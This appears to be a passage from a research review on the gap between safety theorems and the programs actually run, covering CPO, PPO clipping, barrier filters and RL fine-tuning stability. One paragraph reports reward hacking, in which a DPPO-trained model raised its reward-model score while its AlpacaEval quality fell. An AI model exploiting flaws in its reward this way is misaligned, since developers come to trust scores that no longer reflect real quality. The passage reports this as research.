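### Whether a smaller learning rate would have worked

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems at different learning rates. At 10⁻⁶, the difference between the two programs grew and accuracy collapsed at around step 300, but at 10⁻⁷ the difference stayed small.

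The slower run's survival past step 300 is weak evidence by itself, since at one-tenth the learning rate it would need about 3,000 steps to travel the same nominal distance. But the two runs also followed different courses. The faster run improved steadily and then collapsed, while the slower one had a sudden surge at around step 1,500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large steps may carry the weights into sharply curved regions where rounding errors have a greater effect, but they leave the question open.

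Their remedy is to start with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and lower it after responses suddenly become longer. In their runs, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length allows nine times the error. They wait until the step count is 1.8 times what it was at the surge, then repeatedly halve the learning rate until it reaches one-tenth of its starting value. This stabilized training for both models they tested, which had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

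These results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues, who showed that a seemingly tiny learning rate can still be too large, but did not show that every smaller rate would fail. Whether a step is small enough depends on the curvature and the rounding errors, which cannot be determined from the learning rate alone. However, the two papers' results conflict on capping the weights on individual tokens. Capping hastened the collapse in Qi and colleagues' test, but in Zhang and colleagues' work it was the only correction of its kind that prevented one. Neither result is likely to hold for every model and dataset.

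### Larger runs and the behavior they measured

Qi and colleagues also ran five larger experiments comparing DPPO with GRPO and with CISPO, which caps weights but doesn't block updates. They used Qwen3 models with 8 billion or 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 mathematics problems. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ with LoRA. DPPO was stable in all five experiments. CISPO collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and GRPO collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a version that had already learned to reason at length.

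For mixture-of-experts models, developers often record which parts of the network the generating program used and make the training program use the same ones. DPPO outperformed the other methods even when only they used this technique, and adding it improved DPPO further.

All these experiments measured reward, mathematics scores and training stability, but not how often a model refused harmful requests or gave dangerous answers. A collapse in them is therefore a training failure rather than an observed safety failure. The results matter for safety mainly because they show that a developer can't infer from a narrow PPO clipping range alone that a model still behaves like an earlier, tested version. That would require measuring the divergence, using probabilities from the program that serves the model. Even then, many small updates can add up to a large change.

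Stable training can still go wrong, as a further experiment by Qi and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. With DPPO, the reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, while GRPO reached only 45.2. But the later DPPO versions did worse than the step-150 version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward.

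## How papers report the gap

Engstrom and colleagues had to examine OpenAI's code in detail to find the features of PPO that its theory leaves out. Most of the other gaps were easier to find because someone had published a description of them, often in the original paper. But a guarantee usually appears in the abstract, while the exception to it may be in a remark, an implementation section or another group's paper several years later.

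### Five descriptions of CPO

Achiam and colleagues make claims of varying strength about CPO, their trust-region method for policies with a cost limit. In the abstract they claim "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". In the related-work section they drop "near" and call CPO the first method of its kind that "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". Their theorem supports only the abstract's claim, and the excess cost it allows can be very large.

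*Constrained Policy Optimization* explains, just before introducing its algorithm, CPO, that the update with the full guarantee would take "too-small steps in practice". The implementation section then replaces CPO's own update with a linearized one and warns that it "may take a bad step". The closing discussion describes the trained policies as "approximately satisfying constraints". The full paper discloses the gap, but a reader who stops after the related work would expect every policy to be safe.

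In the experiments, most of the curves that compare CPO with other methods show the cost plus a learned safety margin, because the algorithm constrains that sum. The margin is never negative, so these curves can overstate the true cost but not understate it. A separate figure shows the cost with and without the margin.

### What "anytime" means

In their abstract, Allibhoy and Cortés call their safe gradient flow "anytime, when viewed as an algorithm". They also describe the flow there as a continuous-time system, so the claim is accurate for the flow but misleading for a program that takes finite steps. They leave those steps to a remark and to future work.

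Three years later, Wang and Fazlyab wrote that this feasibility "may be lost upon discretization" and gave the example of the disc. They also wrote that the original analysis doesn't address discretization. This is true of the theorems, but leaving out the remark and the preliminary experiments makes it look as if the original paper disclosed less than it did.

Wang and Fazlyab also call their method "anytime", meaning that every point their program computes is feasible. Mestres, Cortés and colleagues apply the word to reinforcement learning policies, but their guarantee is probabilistic and concerns expected cost. They add that, with a suitably chosen cost, the constraint also limits the probability that the system leaves a safe set within a fixed number of steps. The same word can therefore describe guarantees about a continuous path, every point a program computes, or a policy's expected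 cost.

A theorem that covers finite steps may still not guarantee safety. Wang and Fazlyab describe a related method by Michael Muehlebach and colleagues, who analyzed a version with a constant step size and proved that, for convex problems, the squared distance to a best solution shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The intermediate points can still violate the constraints.

### Critics and their own abstracts

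A paper that exposes a gap can also have one between its own abstract and theorem. Springer and colleagues claim in their abstract that the orthogonality between fine-tuning updates and safety-critical directions collapses "under the very dynamics of gradient descent". Their theorem covers only the start of gradient flow and assumes that the original model's responses are already ideal. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealized and offer weaker conditions in an appendix, but they mention neither gradient flow nor the assumption in the abstract.

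The abstract also describes the effect as "invisible to all existing defenses", but the two experiments in the main text measure the Fisher matrix and the overlap score, and neither tests a defense. A limitations paragraph reports that the score fails under LoRA, which the authors interpret as support for their view that the result depends on how the update is parametrized. The abstract should have mentioned this exception because LoRA is such a common way to fine-tune a model.

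*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* was written because its authors considered the problem "commonly overlooked". They write in the abstract that with their repairs "we achieve safety for all states in the safe set". However, a vehicle flying with one of the repaired filters briefly left that filter's safe set. In their 2025 article, Brunke and colleagues describe the earlier repairs as lacking theoretical analysis.

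### How long disclosure took

The table compares six cases. A delay of 0 means that the paper itself disclosed the gap. The barrier filter dates from at least 2017, when Aaron Ames and colleagues published a journal article on the quadratic program behind it.

| Guarantee | Setting of the proof | What people ran | Who reported the gap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gradient flow stays feasible (2022) | Continuous time | Euler steps | Allibhoy and Cortés, in a remark; Wang and Fazlyab, with a counterexample | 0; 3 |
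| Barrier filter keeps a system in its safe set (2017) | Continuously updated command that always affects the barrier's rate of change | Commands held between updates | Singletary and colleagues, on updates; the 2024 paper on practical considerations, on inactive filters | 3; 7 |
| CPO nearly satisfies its cost limit (2017) | Exact advantages and an exact solution | Linearized update with estimated costs | Achiam and colleagues; Ray and colleagues, with a benchmark | 0; 2 |
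| Trust-region bound on performance (2015), which inspired PPO (2017) | Divergence limited in every state | Clipped probability ratios | Wang and colleagues, in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* | 2 after PPO |
| Nearby inputs to a stable neural ODE give nearby outputs (2020) | Continuous time, positive damping, unspecified input change | Adaptive solver, no damping, changes of about 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 0 |
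| Orthogonal updates preserve refusal | First-order approximation at the starting point | Many finite updates | Springer and colleagues (2026) | No single first paper |

These delays are upper limits, since someone may have noticed a gap earlier. For example, Brunke and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Yang, Belta and Tron already chose a controller's update times to keep the system safe between samples.

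In the three cases with a delay of 0, the people who proved the theorem also ran the program, so they saw the approximations they had to make. The delays are longer for barrier filters and PPO, where the program could spread without its users rereading the original theory. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but this is a plausible reason to distrust a guarantee more when it comes from a different paper than the code.

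Some authors also do much more than add a caveat to their own work. Achiam, who helped develop CPO, also co-wrote the Safety Gym benchmark paper, in which CPO usually exceeded its cost limit. Huang and colleagues put the problem in their paper's title, *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

### What survives citation

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes CPO as the first general-purpose method to use a trust region "with theoretical guarantees", but doesn't mention that CPO's implementation relies on approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. Its discussion of related work also cites Safety Gym for its tasks and its measure of safety during training, but leaves out CPO's poor performance there.

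Wang and colleagues showed that PPO's clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence. Seven years later, Springer and colleagues described PPO as a method that keeps updates within a KL trust region. They used such trust regions to justify a small-step approximation of the safety loss, so the mistake affects part of their argument.

Mestres and colleagues handle CPO better. They write that it has safety guarantees at every iteration, then immediately qualify this in one sentence, adding that the practical version uses a first-order approximation that "might violate the safety constraints during training".

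### Hard, probabilistic and approximate guarantees

Surveys classify guarantees by strength. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) covers methods that check a policy after training. A sound verifier never certifies a policy that violates the property, and a complete one can always determine whether a policy satisfies it, given enough time. Probabilistic methods instead bound the chance of unsafe behavior or give an answer with a stated confidence.

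The weaker guarantee can take much less time to compute. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every input for which a network chose an unsafe action. A probabilistic method covered 90.48% of that unsafe region in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

The term "sound and complete" describes how a verifier treats a mathematical model, not whether the model matches the machine. Most of the methods surveyed by Marzari and colleagues check one decision at a time, and only three entries in their main comparison cover whole sequences of decisions. They warn that small errors can add up to a failure even if a policy passes the check at every step, and they note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. They don't classify methods by whether time in the model is continuous or by how long a controller holds each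 command, though they mention that barrier functions give guarantees over continuous-time trajectories.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a hard guarantee means that the agent takes only safe actions and reaches only safe states, even while it is still learning. Such a guarantee requires prior knowledge of the system. The survey excludes methods that only verify a finished policy, which are the only methods Marzari and colleagues survey. A claim that a policy is "provably safe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the guarantee holds during learning or only afterwards.

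Some methods have proofs that apply only approximately to the program, which places them between methods with hard or probabilistic guarantees and those supported only by testing. "Practical Considerations" describes barrier filters as a method that "only approximately provides safety guarantees" once a computer runs it in discrete time. Such a guarantee is harder to use than a probabilistic one, such as a 99% guarantee, which limits how often a system may fail. An approximate guarantee doesn't limit the frequency or depth of violations unless someone derives a bound like the one Taylor and colleagues proved for held commands.

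*ProSh* (2025) claims "strict safety during training", with a guarantee that depends only on the accuracy of one learned component. The paper suggests that a margin that adapts to this accuracy could ensure safety even early in training, which implies that the current method may not. Its theory also focuses on deterministic environments. The conclusion states all of this, which is good disclosure, but "strict" is a strong word for a guarantee that relies on a learned estimate.

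An approximation can preserve a guarantee. *SafeAdapt* (2026) requires a policy's most likely action in each state to be safe. A policy either meets or fails this condition, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so optimization uses a smooth substitute, the total probability of the safe actions. If n actions are safe and their total probability exceeds n/(n + 1), the original condition provably holds. With three safe actions, for example, a total above 0.75 means that at least one of them has a probability above 0.25 and every unsafe action has a probability below 0.25, so the most likely action is safe.

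The same method addresses step size by certifying a box in parameter space. Every policy inside the box is safe on a given set of states, so an update of any length is acceptable if it ends inside the box. The certificate doesn't cover states outside that set.

### No count, and no known accident

The six cases can't show how common these gaps are, because they include only gaps that someone reported. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to take a random sample of papers with safety theorems and compare each theorem with the code. None of the surveys and papers discussed here attempts this.

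None of these papers traces an accident in a deployed system to a finite step or a linearization, or describes a correction or retraction over one. The failures on physical machines in earlier sections happened in experiments. The absence of reported accidents is only weak evidence that none have occurred, since the papers weren't accident investigations. Even an investigator would need a record of the controller's update times and commands to tell a sampling error from a bad model or a faulty sensor.

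The lack of retractions is less surprising, because a journal has nothing to retract when a theorem is correct and only its application is wrong. A mistake in the mathematics, such as the extra factor of λ in the fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues, would merit a correction.

### The case for current practice

Idealized proofs are useful even when they don't cover the final program. Allibhoy and Cortés point out that researchers have long used continuous-time systems as a first step toward discrete algorithms, and their own flow led to one by Wang and Fazlyab and another by Mestres and colleagues. Both groups added a quadratic term to the flow and proved safety for finite steps. Mestres and colleagues also used the flow to prove that their updates converge, through stochastic approximation, a theory that relates noisy updates with shrinking step sizes to a continuous path. This later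 work might have taken longer if Allibhoy and Cortés had waited for a complete theory of finite steps.

"Practical Considerations" acknowledges that approximate filters also have a good practical record. If an engineer insists on a complete proof, the sampling margins or discrete-time barriers it requires may make the filter too conservative or too slow to use.

This is a good defense of the methods, but not of the claims in the abstracts. A record of successful flights is a reason to use a filter, and a paper can report it as such, but it doesn't prove that the theorem applies under the conditions of those flights.

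### What a complete report would state

The missing information usually takes little space to report. A paper on a controller should give the sampling interval, and a paper on training should give the step size and any rule that changes it. Both should list the constants in their theorems and state whether each was proved, estimated from samples or assumed, because these provide very different levels of assurance.

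Brunke and colleagues come close to this standard in their simulation. They report the update rate, command limits, barrier functions and the reserve each barrier needs, and they publish the code. They also acknowledge that sampling is often the only way to check whether the filter has an acceptable command in every state. Their account of the quadrotor flights omits the reserve, so a reader can't tell whether the theorem applied.

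Authors should then put their own settings into the theorem. Eckel and colleagues ran CPO with a KL limit of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, for which the worst-case excess cost is the 1,400ε_C calculated earlier (ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage in any state). In their simplest tasks, the cost limit is 5, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and each step costs at most 1. An episode can therefore exceed the limit by at most 45, so the bound is vacuous once ε_C passes about 0.03. An estimate of ε_C from the training data would show whether the bound was vacuous in their experiments.

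Reports of safety violations need more detail than a final average provides. Eckel and colleagues note that benchmarks usually report the final policy's cost, and sometimes the average cost per step during training. Neither figure distinguishes a brief contact with the edge of the safe region from a long stay outside it. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest run of unsafe steps is 8 in one and 3 in the other. Their measure divides the longest run by the episode length, which gives 0.16 and 0.06 for episodes of 50 steps. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a stage of training. For a physical system, it also matters how far each violation goes past the safety limit and how many trials were run.

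Authors should state plainly when a guarantee doesn't apply. Brunke and colleagues do this for a simulation at 100 updates a second, where "theoretical guarantees no longer hold". But they don't show the results of that run, so readers who want to check have to run the published code.
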